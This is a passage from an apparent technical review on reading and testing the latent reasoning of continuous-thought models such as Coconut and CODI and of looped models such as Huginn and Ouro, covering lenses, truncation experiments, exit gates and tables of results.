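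Verified solutions were up to 62 percentage points less common when Coconut on GPT-2 answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly, so readable thoughts could be a sign that an answer is right. Problem length may explain some of that gap, because thoughts about long problems are harder to read and the problems are probably harder to solve. CODI's rates of verified solutions on GPT-2 and Llama were within eight points of each other. Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, and truncation had also shown that Coconut depends on few of its thoughts on Llama.

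Forward chaining gives better evidence than a static readout, because the number in the thought has to change as the calculation predicts. But the edit changes the question and therefore every later hidden state, so the test can't show whether the model later uses the number in the thought, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does.

The method also needs steps with distinguishable results. It would not work on logic puzzles where every step ends in "true" or "false".

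### Chains with missing values

Liang and Pan used the lens on problems that have only one possible sequence of intermediate values. In the two-step version of their modular arithmetic task, the value $s_2$ was readable at all six thoughts of their small CODI model, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. On longer chains, only the last one or two values were readable, even with 31 steps and twenty thoughts.

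The model may store the missing values in a form that does not resemble its output vocabulary, or it may not compute them at all. Liang and Pan also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that can recover a value from any consistent direction in the hidden state. The probes found no full chain of values either, which makes it more likely that the model does not compute the missing values.

Liang and Pan's explanation, that many steps under a composite modulus discard information, can be made exact. A step computes $s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod m$. If $d = \gcd(x_t, m)$, then exactly $d$ different values of $s_{t-1}$ lead to each possible result. With $m=50$ and $x_t=10$, for example, ten starting values share each result, and only five results are possible. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, so about 59% of steps lose information. In a long chain, the expected number of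 steps since the last such loss is

$$\frac{20/49}{1-20/49} \approx 0.7$$

A single loss often only halves the possibilities, so the earlier inputs still matter, but repeated losses leave less and less to remember.

Liang and Pan repeated the experiment with chains of randomly chosen lookup tables instead of arithmetic. On long chains, the last intermediate value could still be decoded when some tables mapped several inputs to the same output, but not when every table was reversible. It had also been undecodable under a prime modulus.

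The model's low accuracy under a prime modulus suggests that it had failed to learn the calculation, so its unreadable thoughts there are not evidence of successful reasoning in an unfamiliar encoding.

### Parallel search in Coconut

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut solves ProsQA by considering several routes at once. Each thought would represent a number of possible next categories, and the model would work through the graph level by level, as in a breadth-first search. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the designers of Ouro) gave this idea a theoretical basis in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025). They described a transformer in which thought $i$ is the average embedding of all the categories $V_i$ that can be reached in $i$ links:

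$$z_i = \frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{v \in V_i} e_v$$

To look for such a search, Hao and colleagues stopped Coconut after $k$ thoughts and let it continue in words. A written step in ProsQA begins with "Every", so they gave the model that word and multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each category's name:

$$p(\text{category}) = \prod_i p\big(\mathrm{tok}_i \mid \text{context}, \text{"Every"}, \mathrm{tok}_{<i}\big)$$

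After one thought, the candidates were the categories one link away, and after two thoughts, they were the categories two links away. The probability was spread over several candidates at first and later concentrated on those that lead to the right answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe object that Coconut's staged training included writing steps after some thoughts, so its ability to do so doesn't show that it needs the thoughts to solve the puzzle. They found that the category ranked highest in the thoughts was the model's final answer. This suggests that Coconut reaches an answer early, perhaps before its first thought.

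Rizvi-Martel and colleagues sorted the categories into the correct next step, neighbours on wrong branches, the final answer and everything else, and tracked the probability of each group through the whole latent phase. In a GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning, the correct next step had the highest probability early on, and the final answer overtook it only at the last step. In Coconut on GPT-2, the final answer had the highest probability from the start. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in GPT-2 and three other models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

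The result changed when they trained models from scratch instead of starting from a pretrained one. These models learned a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, and in training they had to name the $i$-th node on the path after $i$ thoughts. Their thoughts gave most of the probability to the correct next node but left a good deal on its neighbours. Accuracy also fell steeply without thoughts:

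| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that only models trained from scratch hold several candidates at once. This is the best evidence for parallel search, but the training method weakens it. The number of thoughts determines which node such a model names, and the model was never trained to name the last node without thoughts. Removing them should therefore make accuracy collapse whether or not they contain a search. The training also forces the next node to be readable. The probability on its neighbours may reflect only uncertainty about which branch is right, which can occur in any model that predicts a next word. Showing that the model carries all the branches forward would require editing one of them in a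 thought and checking what follows.

Another experiment does fit the idea that a thought needs room for several candidates. It compared models with about 15 million parameters each. A wide model with two layers scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while a narrow model with twelve layers gained little from them, scoring 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without.

### Search patterns in the controls

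If feeding vectors back produces the search pattern, a model without feedback should lack it. Aswal and colleagues repeated Hao and colleagues' measurement on their Coconut and CODI models and on the controls from the earlier experiments, all built on GPT-2. The table shows how often the most probable candidate was correct.

| Model | 1 thought | 2 thoughts | 3 thoughts | 4 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
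| Coconut | 65.1% | 63.2% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| Pause tokens | 64.9% | 71.6% | 88.6% | 97.3% |
| Coconut, perturbed schedule | 90.7% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| CODI | 64.4% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Written reasoning only | 83.9% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 70.3% |

The pause-token model closely matches Coconut, and its probability concentrates on fewer candidates at the same rate. The perturbed Coconut feeds its vectors back just as the ordinary one does, yet it shows the opposite pattern. Feeding vectors back is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Coconut's pattern.

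The staged training explains these results better. At stage $k$, both Coconut and the pause-token model learn to write step $k+1$ after their placeholder positions, which is almost exactly what the measurement tests. The perturbed Coconut returns to early stages throughout training, which would explain why it names early steps so well.

The even spread over several candidates is also less impressive because it covers only a tiny share of the total probability. After one thought, the candidates' combined probability rounded to zero in both Coconut and the pause-token model, with nearly all the probability on other words.

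The measurement can succeed even on a model that cannot solve the puzzles. An untrained GPT-2, which answers 2.4% of them correctly, ranked a correct first step highest 81.3% of the time before any continuous thoughts. This may be because the right category tends to appear more often in the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a similar shortcut in PrOntoQA, where every puzzle can be solved by always moving to the category with the most outgoing links. A model can approximate this by counting how often each name occurs.

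The models may still be searching. The pause-token model could compare several routes in its ordinary layers, and Coconut could do the same while it reads the question. The controls show only that the pattern is not evidence for a search that works by feeding thoughts back into the model.

### Storage and computation in CODI

The second claimed mechanism is for arithmetic. *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) describes CODI as alternating between steps that store numbers (even-numbered, counting from zero) and steps that calculate with them (odd-numbered). In its experiments, disturbing the features that represent numbers did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the model was forced to answer early, its answers became more accurate after the calculation steps.

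Aswal and colleagues checked how widely this alternation occurs by counting how often the decoded tokens included an intermediate value from the written solution. They also tested a model trained only to write its reasoning, forcing it through the same latent positions. The table gives the results for GPT-2, with the states numbered from one as before.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | All |
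|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1% | 0.5% | 73.0% | 0.4% | 70.8% | 0.5% | 70.1% | 41.5% |
| Coconut | 29.4% | 73.0% | 19.7% | 71.6% | 30.4% | 64.8% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| Written reasoning only | 51.6% | 7.1% | 40.6% | 10.3% | 39.4% | 12.1% | 36.2% | 28.2% |
| Pause tokens | 65.4% | 65.6% | 64.3% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 58.9% | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

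CODI alternates almost perfectly. The written-reasoning model also alternates, though more weakly, and it never learned to reason in vectors, so the alternation doesn't require CODI's training. It may come from the written solutions, where punctuation follows each result. Formatting marks do appear between the numbers in the readouts of CODI on GPT-2.

The pause-token model's intermediate values are readable more often than CODI's, but equally often at every position. This suggests that a model can produce readable numbers without feedback, though the alternation between positions might require it. Coconut also alternates, but its numbers appear in the other half of the states. Its alternation probably holds only on average, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw no regular alternation in Coconut, and the two results in the crossword problem appear in the second and fifth states.

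The layout also differs between models trained by the same method. In Aswal and colleagues' CODI on Llama, the third state matched an intermediate value in only 0.8% of problems and the fifth in 19.5%. In Cywinski and colleagues' CODI, also on Llama, the third and fifth thoughts were the ones that held the values. We therefore can't assume that the positions that hold values in one trained model will hold them in another, even if the method and the base model are the same.

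Aswal and colleagues also argue that the thoughts are not an ordered scratchpad, because the match between the $t$-th thought and the $t$-th written step drops quickly, from 63.9% at the first state to 15.3% at the third in CODI on GPT-2. But this test is too strict. If a model uses two thoughts for each step, its second result belongs in the third or fourth thought, and the test counts it as misplaced. Backtracking is a fairer test of order because it only requires operands to come before results, and most correct answers pass it.

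### Readable but unused

A number can be readable in a thought without influencing the answer, because the lens and the rest of the model process the thought differently. The lens multiplies the thought by the output matrix. The model passes the thought through all its layers, and later positions draw on the results through attention, which uses other matrices. A component of the thought that dominates the lens's output may therefore hardly matter to the model's later computation. The number may also be copied from the question positions, which the thought positions attend to and where Cywinski and colleagues found traces of intermediate results before the first thought.

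Liang and Pan's two-step problems show most directly that a value can be readable in a thought without having much effect on the answer. The value $s_2$ was readable at every thought, but swapping it changed the answer mainly at the first two. On ProsQA, the final answer is the most probable category in Coconut's thoughts from the start, yet removing all the thoughts does not change accuracy.

Comparisons between models point the same way. Among Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 models trained with latent positions, the pause-token model has the most readable intermediate values, yet deleting its gradient directions cost it only three points of accuracy, compared with 26 for Coconut. On Llama, readability and accuracy come apart completely:

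| Model on Llama | Intermediate values readable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Pause tokens | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Untrained | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Coconut, perturbed schedule | 9.0% | 51.7% |

The most accurate model has the least readable thoughts. It also keeps nearly all of its accuracy without them, so they may contain little information.

Attention to a token also doesn't show that the model uses it. On ProsQA, the pause-token model puts considerable attention on its pause tokens from the answer position, but it answers just as well without them.

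A readout can also miss something the model uses, because a thought can affect the answer through directions that do not line up with any word. Decoding is most useful for proposing what a thought contains, so that an experimenter can choose a donor and predict the effect of a swap. In the team problem, swaps had the predicted effect often enough to show that the model uses the number in its fifth thought, which the readout alone could not have shown.

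### Thoughts trained to be readable

Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be a product of this training.

Liang and Pan tested the idea on 31-step problems by removing parts of CODI's loss. Without the loss that aligns the student with the teacher, the last intermediate values were still readable. When they also removed the loss for writing out the steps, the values disappeared. Training the model to write out the steps therefore seems to matter more for readability than the alignment. But a model that no longer solves the task would also lack readable values, so this comparison is only convincing if accuracy does not drop much.

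The written-reasoning control supports the same explanation. Training GPT-2 to write solutions, without any latent training, raised its share of readable values from 0.4% to 28.2%. Llama already reaches 30.7% before fine-tuning, and training it to write solutions doesn't improve this (27.4%). Llama probably learned enough arithmetic from its general training text to produce plausible numbers, so values can be readable even without training on written solutions to these problems.

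SIM-CoT trains thoughts to be readable by using an auxiliary decoder that has to produce each written step from the corresponding thought. This makes a thought more likely to contain its step, but it doesn't make the model use that step. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, SIM-CoT solved ProsQA about as well without thoughts as with them. A trained decoder can also add details it has learned to predict, so its fluent output may include information that isn't in the thought.

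Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, build readability into the vector that passes from one iteration to the next. They start from the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final states on average, and uses this to find a direction at that layer for each word:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \tilde h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \tilde D_\ell = J_\ell^\top W^\top$$

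Here $\tilde h_{L,t'}$ is the normalised final state at the same or a later position. Scaling each column of $\tilde D_\ell$ to length one gives a dictionary $D_\ell$ with one direction per vocabulary entry. At the end of each iteration, J-CoT approximates the state $h$ by a weighted sum of these directions:

$$a = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert h - D_\ell a\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\lVert a\rVert_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert a\rVert^2$$

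The penalty $\lambda_1$ keeps most weights at zero. Only the weights $a$ pass to the next iteration, where an earlier layer's dictionary turns them back into a vector. The main experiments use a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters. Eight placeholder positions carry the weights from layer 28 back to layer 12, for up to eight iterations.

J-CoT carries only weighted words from one iteration to the next, so the carried state can be listed in full, even in the version that needs no further training. The logit lens gives a less complete readout, because information missing from the top tokens can still influence the model. Within an iteration, however, J-CoT computes with ordinary hidden states and can still use the question.

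This restriction did not lower accuracy. Across eight tests of mathematics, science and programming, the version without extra training averaged 47.9%, compared with 47.5% for a Coconut model with SIM-CoT's loss and 45.8% for written reasoning. A version with trained placeholders and a trained control on how strongly the weights re-enter averaged 50.2%. In a separate comparison on four tests, preventing J-CoT from reading the carried weights reduced its average from 53.9% to 49.5%, so the weights contribute to its accuracy.

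A list of weighted words is still not an explanation. Wu and colleagues say their state is not a decoded rationale, and they do not require its labels to be complete concepts. The vocabulary has far more entries than the state has dimensions, so different combinations of words can produce similar vectors. The exact sizes of the weights may also contain information that the words don't suggest. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether a person could predict the model's next step from the list. To test that, researchers could change the weight on one word, such as a number, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

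Training on text, especially written solutions, thus seems to explain much of why continuous thoughts are currently readable, but nobody has yet decoded a continuous-thought model that learned without written solutions. Looped models such as Huginn and Ouro offer a partial comparison because they learned to use their loops on general text, with no written step assigned to any loop.

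## Stopping and reading the loops of recurrent-depth models

Truncating a looped model is simpler than truncating Coconut or CODI because it has no latent phase to close with a special token. The experimenter runs fewer loops and passes the state to the output layers. Decoding a looped model can involve the same steps, so truncation and decoding do not always provide independent evidence.

### When stopping and decoding are the same

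Suppose that Huginn normally runs 32 loops and an experimenter wants to know what it would answer after 8. The experimenter can run 8 loops and let the model answer. Alternatively, the model can run all 32 loops while the experimenter saves the state after loop 8 and later passes it through the coda and the output matrix. If every position in the text stops at loop 8, both procedures compute

$$p^{(8)} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(s_8))\big)\Big)$$

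Here $C$ stands for the two coda layers alone. Ouro has no coda, so its version is just $\mathrm{softmax}(W h^{(t)})$.

Stopping Huginn after loop 8 gives the same answer as decoding its state at the end of loop 8 in a full run, because later loops don't affect earlier ones. Attention in loop 8 reads what earlier positions computed in loop 8, never what they computed in later loops. The state $s_8$ is therefore the same whether or not the model continues, as long as both runs start from the same random noise. A single full run gives the truncated answer at every loop, so agreement between the two methods confirms nothing, since both make the same measurement.

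The equality fails when tokens stop at different loops. Models keep a cache of the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, and Ouro needs a separate set for each loop. If an earlier token stopped at loop 2 and a later one continues to loop 3, the later token looks for entries that the earlier one never produced. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, point out that Ouro's released code avoids this by running every loop for every token, whatever its exit gate decides. This preserves the equality but saves no computation. Their own solution, Ragged KV, lets the later token read the earlier token's last available entries. At loop $d$, it reads those that token $i$ computed at loop

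$$b_i = \min(d, e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the loop at which token $i$ stopped. The later token now works with different information than in a full run, so its prediction may differ too.

Longer answers cause a similar problem. If the truncated model generates a different word from the full model, the two continue from different texts. States saved from a full run therefore show what the model would predict at each loop given the full model's text, not what it would have generated with fewer loops.

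The equality also fails if the readout skips part of the model's output layers. Applying the output matrix directly to one of Huginn's states leaves out the coda, so the result is not the answer that Huginn would give if stopped there.

### Accuracy after each loop

Mishra and colleagues tested Ouro by stopping every token at the same loop. The table shows its average accuracy on four tests where the model scores given answers, four where the 1.4-billion-parameter model writes its own answers, and six where Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version fine-tuned for reasoning, writes its own.

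| Loops | 1.4B, scoring answers | 1.4B, writing answers | 2.6B-Thinking, writing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.9% | 35.8% | 48.9% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| 4 | 67.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |

When stopped at loop 2, the smaller model loses 5 points if it is scoring answers and 28 if it is writing them. These results come from different tests, but errors also accumulate in a written answer because each wrong word becomes part of the text the model continues from. The fourth loop adds little except when the smaller model writes answers.

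Ouro can answer after two loops partly because it learned to predict at the end of every loop. Mishra and colleagues also stopped Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which has no early-exit training, after the first of its two loops. Its text became incoherent and its scores fell to zero. Its output layers had not learned to read the state after the first loop, so this failure doesn't mean that the second loop does all the reasoning.

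Models trained with varying numbers of loops tolerate truncation better. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, halved the number of loops in Huginn and two other kinds of looped model. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. However, predictions can change even when accuracy does not. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Huginn scores 37.6% with either 16 or 32 loops, yet its prediction after loop 16 differs from its final one on 7% of the questions. Its prediction after the first loop differs from the final one on 51%.

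Early predictions contain useful information even when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues took the change in the model's scores from the first loop to the last and extended it:

$$z' = z_R + \omega(z_R - z_1)$$

With the size of $\omega$ adjusted to the model's uncertainty, this raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 61.9% to 73.3%. On multiple-choice questions, the gains came mostly where the model's top two options were close. Later loops thus seem to move the prediction in a consistent direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

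### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

A truncated answer shows what the model would say, but not the steps behind it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such steps in Huginn on short arithmetic problems like $(9+8)\times2$. A system message and four examples told the model to give only the answer. With 16 loops, the input passes through 68 layers, and they decoded the state $s_i$ after each of them in two ways:

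$$z_i^{\text{logit}} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(s_i), \qquad z_i^{\text{coda}} = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(C(\mathrm{norm}(s_i))\big)$$

The logit lens skips the coda, while the coda lens includes it. Their outputs differed sharply and depended on which of the four core layers (R1 to R4) had produced the state. At R4, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At R1, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, while the coda lens gave "answer" and "clarification".

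As expected, the coda lens works at R4, because R4 ends the loop and the coda normally receives only R4's output. At R4, the coda lens is the same as truncation. At R1, it feeds the coda a state from the middle of a loop, which the coda was never trained to handle.

The logit lens result at R4 is less certain. On chat prompts, Wang and Reid found that the logit lens gave the actual next token its highest probability at the end of each loop, where Lu and colleagues found its output least readable. The different prompts and token positions may explain this. Lu and colleagues looked only at the position just before an arithmetic answer, whereas Wang and Reid averaged over all positions.

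Lu and colleagues then tested whether intermediate results appear before final ones. If a model solves $2\times3+1$ step by step, 6 should rank above 7 in earlier loops and below it later. They ranked both tokens after every loop, using R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens. On average, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. The order reversed briefly around loop 6 in most examples, which might mean that the model was revising its answer, but they did not explain the reversal. They concluded that there was little evidence of a latent chain of thought.

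This is weak evidence that no such chain exists. The model answered only 19% of the 2,000 problems correctly. Of those, Lu and colleagues kept the 67 whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. With single-digit results, the model may have memorized some of the answers or may calculate them within one pass through the core layers, and comparing whole loops would then show no order between the two results. It may also calculate the intermediate result at an earlier position in the question, which Lu and colleagues did not decode.

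Their baseline is also too easy to beat, because they compared the two results with the word "the". Any digit should rise above "the" once the model is predicting a number. A digit that plays no part in the problem would have been a better control, since the intermediate result would have to outrank other plausible digits. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a latent chain might be too subtle or too distributed for their tools to detect.

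Their results on the 1,319 GSM8K word problems do not depend on a lens. Without written reasoning, accuracy changed as follows:

| Loops | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.11% | 4.47% | 4.78% | 4.93% | 4.70% | 4.93% | 4.62% |

Huginn solves about 24 more problems with 32 loops than with 4, and its results from 8 loops upwards are within about six problems of one another. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it solves 24.9% or 38.1% of the problems, depending on how strictly the answer's format is marked. Huginn still runs its loops for every word of that reasoning, so this compares loops alone with loops plus text. Extra loops do not replace written steps for this model on these problems, but they may help it produce each step.

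### Ouro's exit gate

If $\lambda_d$ is the stopping probability that Ouro's gate gives after loop $d$, the probability that a token stops at exactly that loop is

$$\pi(d) = \lambda_d \prod_{r<d}(1-\lambda_r) \quad (d<4), \qquad \pi(4) = \prod_{r<4}(1-\lambda_r)$$

The model adds up these probabilities and stops at the first loop where the total reaches a chosen threshold, rather than drawing a loop at random from them.

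Wang and Reid measured average probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for the four loops of Ouro-2.6B on Wikipedia text, so the running totals are 0.03, 0.17, 0.51 and 1. A token with these probabilities would stop at loop 3 if the threshold were 0.5 and at loop 4 if it were 0.6.

Wang and Reid also decoded the state at the end of each loop. The most probable token was the same after loops 3 and 4 in 92% of cases. They take the gate as further evidence that the model has mostly finished by loop 3, and say that it would stop there for a third of tokens. However, the average probability of 0.34 does not imply this, because if every token had the average probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 on the cumulative probability would stop all of them at loop 3. The gate also puts almost half of its probability on the fourth loop, even though that loop rarely changes the prediction.

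Mishra and colleagues found that tokens do in fact behave much alike. Depending on the threshold, Ouro stops most of them at loop 2 or loop 3, almost none at loop 1, and usually at the same loop as the token before. They attribute this to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{d=1}^{4}\pi_i(d)\,\ell_{i,d} - \beta H(\pi_i)\Big)$$

The prediction loss of token $i$ at loop $d$ is $\ell_{i,d}$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the four probabilities are equal. The entropy term applies to each token separately, so it pushes a comma and a difficult number towards the same even spread. Mishra and colleagues instead apply the pressure to the average over all tokens, $\bar\pi = \frac1N\sum_i \pi_i$:

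$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{4}\pi_i(d)\,\ell_{i,d} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi^{p})$$

where $\pi^p$ is the desired overall distribution. Four tokens can then stop at four different loops with complete certainty and still average out to an even spread. In models with 160 million parameters, this change alone made tokens stop at a much wider range of loops, and in the few samples that Mishra and colleagues inspected, commas and spaces stopped early. Ouro's gate also went through a second training stage, in which it learned to predict whether another loop would reduce the loss, but this evidently did not undo the uniformity.

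The gate may still help identify which tokens need more loops. With Ragged KV and a threshold of 0.3, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking used 2.3 loops on average and scored 58.5%, compared with 48.9% when every token stopped at loop 2. Running a minority of tokens past loop 2 thus brought most of the benefit of a third loop. Running the same number of randomly chosen tokens past loop 2 would show how much of this gain depends on the gate's choices.

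*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compares Ouro's gate with simple rules, such as stopping when the model is confident or when its state has nearly stopped changing. Across six tests and two sizes of Ouro, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve cases and used fewer loops in seven. The differences were mostly small, so the gate seems about as good as these rules.

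They also trained small looped models on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per problem and up to six loops. Each loop had a fixed weight in the training loss for some models, while a gate set the weights for others. The table shows how many loops the models needed to reach 95% accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Weight of each loop in training | Stopping rule | Average loops |
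|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same loop for every problem | 4.50 |
| Equal | Stop when confident | 2.19 |
| Higher for early loops | Same loop for every problem | 2.50 |
| Higher for early loops | Stop when confident | 1.38 |
| Set by a linear gate, favouring early loops | Gate | 2.80 |
| Set by a two-layer gate, favouring early loops | Gate | 3.58 |

The learned gates gave harder problems more loops, so their main weakness was not a failure to recognise difficulty. Popescu and colleagues froze a model trained with fixed weights and fitted a new gate to it, which worked well. Fitting a new gate to a model that had trained with a gate did not help, because the original gate's weights had shaped the model's intermediate states, and those states did not contain good early answers.

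The models in the first and third rows have the same architecture and task, but one needs 4.5 loops and the other needs 2.5 because its training rewarded early answers more. In every truncation result, the loop at which an answer becomes correct therefore depends partly on the training loss and does not measure how many steps the problem requires.

### Converged or idle

If running more loops doesn't change the answer, they might seem to do nothing. They may also have reached a fixed point, a state that the loop maps back to itself. Take a one-number model with the update $s_i = 0.5\,s_{i-1} + 1$, which answers by rounding its state to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up:

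| Loop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The answer stops changing at loop 2, while the state keeps approaching the value 2. Every loop performs the same calculation, and the later ones don't change the answer because the earlier ones have already brought the state close to 2. Changing the state to 10 would distinguish these loops from ones that simply copy their input, which truncation cannot do. The next loops would bring the state back towards 2 (6, 4, 3 and so on), whereas copying loops would leave it at 10.

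Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops on GSM8K problems and measured how far each state was from the one before. Three settled quickly: Huginn, Parcae (which has a mechanism for keeping its loop stable) and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

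A settled model is still active within each loop. Write one loop as $S = B_k \circ \dots \circ B_1$, where each $B$ is a layer, and suppose that $S(X') = X'$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

$$B_1\big(B_k(\dots B_2(Y')\dots)\big) = Y', \qquad Y' = B_1(X')$$

So $Y'$ is also a fixed point of the loop that starts one layer later. Each layer can have its own fixed point, and the state then goes through the same cycle in every loop. This probably explains why the readouts of Lu and colleagues kept alternating between numbers and unrelated words even in late loops.

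Convergence also fits the flat GSM8K results from 32 to 256 loops. Huginn's loops can still be useful even when its states converge. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes to answer ARC Easy questions from Huginn's states, and the probes' accuracy rose steeply over about the first ten loops before levelling off.

For a few tokens, the state never settles. Geiping and colleagues had seen states that circle or drift steadily, and Blayney and colleagues found this in 0.02% of Huginn's tokens, or 0.14% with a long system prompt describing a persona. With that prompt, 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. The exact figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye.

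Ouro's most probable token rarely changes after loop 3, but its state keeps changing, and running it beyond its usual four loops makes it less accurate. Blayney and colleagues could make small versions of Parcae stable or unstable by changing one number, $\rho$, which sets how much of the state carries over from one loop to the next. These models were trained with at most 16 loops. With $\rho = 0.25$, they remained stable far beyond that, but with $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and their predictions got worse.

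Truncation can also miss that a loop mattered during training. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) built a model in which ordinary layers propose an output and a looped module refines it until it reaches a fixed point. During training, the proposal moved closer to that fixed point. By the end, the model predicted text about as well without the loop as with it, whereas Parcae improved up to about eight loops. With 140 million parameters, the new model without its loop matched or beat a Parcae of the same size running eight loops. Truncating the finished model would suggest that the loop does nothing, although training with it had taught the other layers to produce an output near the fixed point. Similarly, most of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA came from training and remained when the thoughts were removed.

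### Loop ends trained to be decodable

Ouro's training makes its loop ends easy to read. Using the logit lens, Wang and Reid found that the token the model produced next had a probability of 0.61 to 0.65 at the end of every loop. In the middle of a loop, the lens's top token matched the token produced only 1% to 7% of the time.

Blayney and colleagues saw the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. Within each of Ouro's later loops, the logit lens's accuracy started high, fell and rose again. The early layers seem to convert the state out of a form that suits prediction, and the last layers seem to convert it back. Much of what looks like progress within a loop may therefore be translation into the output format rather than new reasoning.

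In Huginn, the top logit-lens token matches the next word 15% to 25% of the time throughout the loops. In Qwen3.6, an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, the rate never exceeds 9% in the middle layers. Wang and Reid attribute Huginn's higher rate to its training with a random number of loops, but they did not test this by training a version with a fixed number. Either way, readable tokens at the end of a loop are better evidence of how the model was trained than of whether it reasons in words.

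### The Jacobian lens across loops

In the middle of a loop, the logit lens can miss information that the model has not yet converted into output form. The Jacobian lens, on which Wu and colleagues built J-CoT, can recover some of it. To apply this lens to a looped model, Wang and Reid treat each use of a layer as a separate virtual layer. Layer $\ell$ in loop $k$ of Ouro-2.6B, counting both from zero, becomes virtual layer $48k+\ell$. The lens from virtual layer $v$ to a target $t$ is then

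$$J_{v\to t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad p_v = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{v\to t}\,h_v)\big)$$

They averaged across 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. Because every loop runs the same weights, ordinary recording software can silently keep only the last loop's values, so they had to make it record each loop separately.

At first, Wang and Reid used the model's final state as the target throughout. The lens then showed mostly punctuation in Ouro's first three loops, as if those loops contained nothing. This happened because the lens averages effects across texts. If a change to the state pushes the target up in one text and down in another, the two effects cancel, and this happens more often over long distances. When they fitted a separate lens for each loop, with the end of that loop as its target, meaningful words appeared from loop 2.

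In Huginn, a lens works only over the last one or two loops before its target. In one run on a prompt asking for the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at loop 4 ranked Tokyo first in loops 2 and 3, one aimed at loop 8 ranked it first in loop 7, and one aimed at loop 12 ranked it first in loops 10 and 11. An experimenter with only the loop-12 lens might conclude that Huginn first reaches the answer around loop 10, even though the answer was present by loop 2 or 3.

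Uneven spacing between targets can also create a trend. Wang and Reid counted how often certain words appeared in Huginn's readouts for a question about the largest land animal. With four lenses, the count rose through the loops, as if the model were gathering information. But states in later loops were, on average, closer to their targets. After they added a target at the end of every loop, the trend disappeared:

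| | Four targets | A target at every loop end |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | 638 | 1,622 |
| Virtual layers with no matching words | 32 | 0 |
| Count across the loops | Rises | Roughly level after the first few loops |

Only the coda still stood out, with a much higher count than any loop. Fitting so many lenses may be unnecessary, since the lenses for loops 8 and 12 are almost identical when compared at the same distance from their targets (cosine similarity 0.9991). The same core layers do nearly the same thing on average in each loop, so one lens can serve several loops.

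### The country shaped like a boot

Wang and Reid's clearest example of an intermediate step is the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To complete it, a model has to identify Italy, which the prompt doesn't name. They read the middle layers of each of Ouro's loops through a lens aimed at the end of that loop:

| Loop | What the middle layers show |
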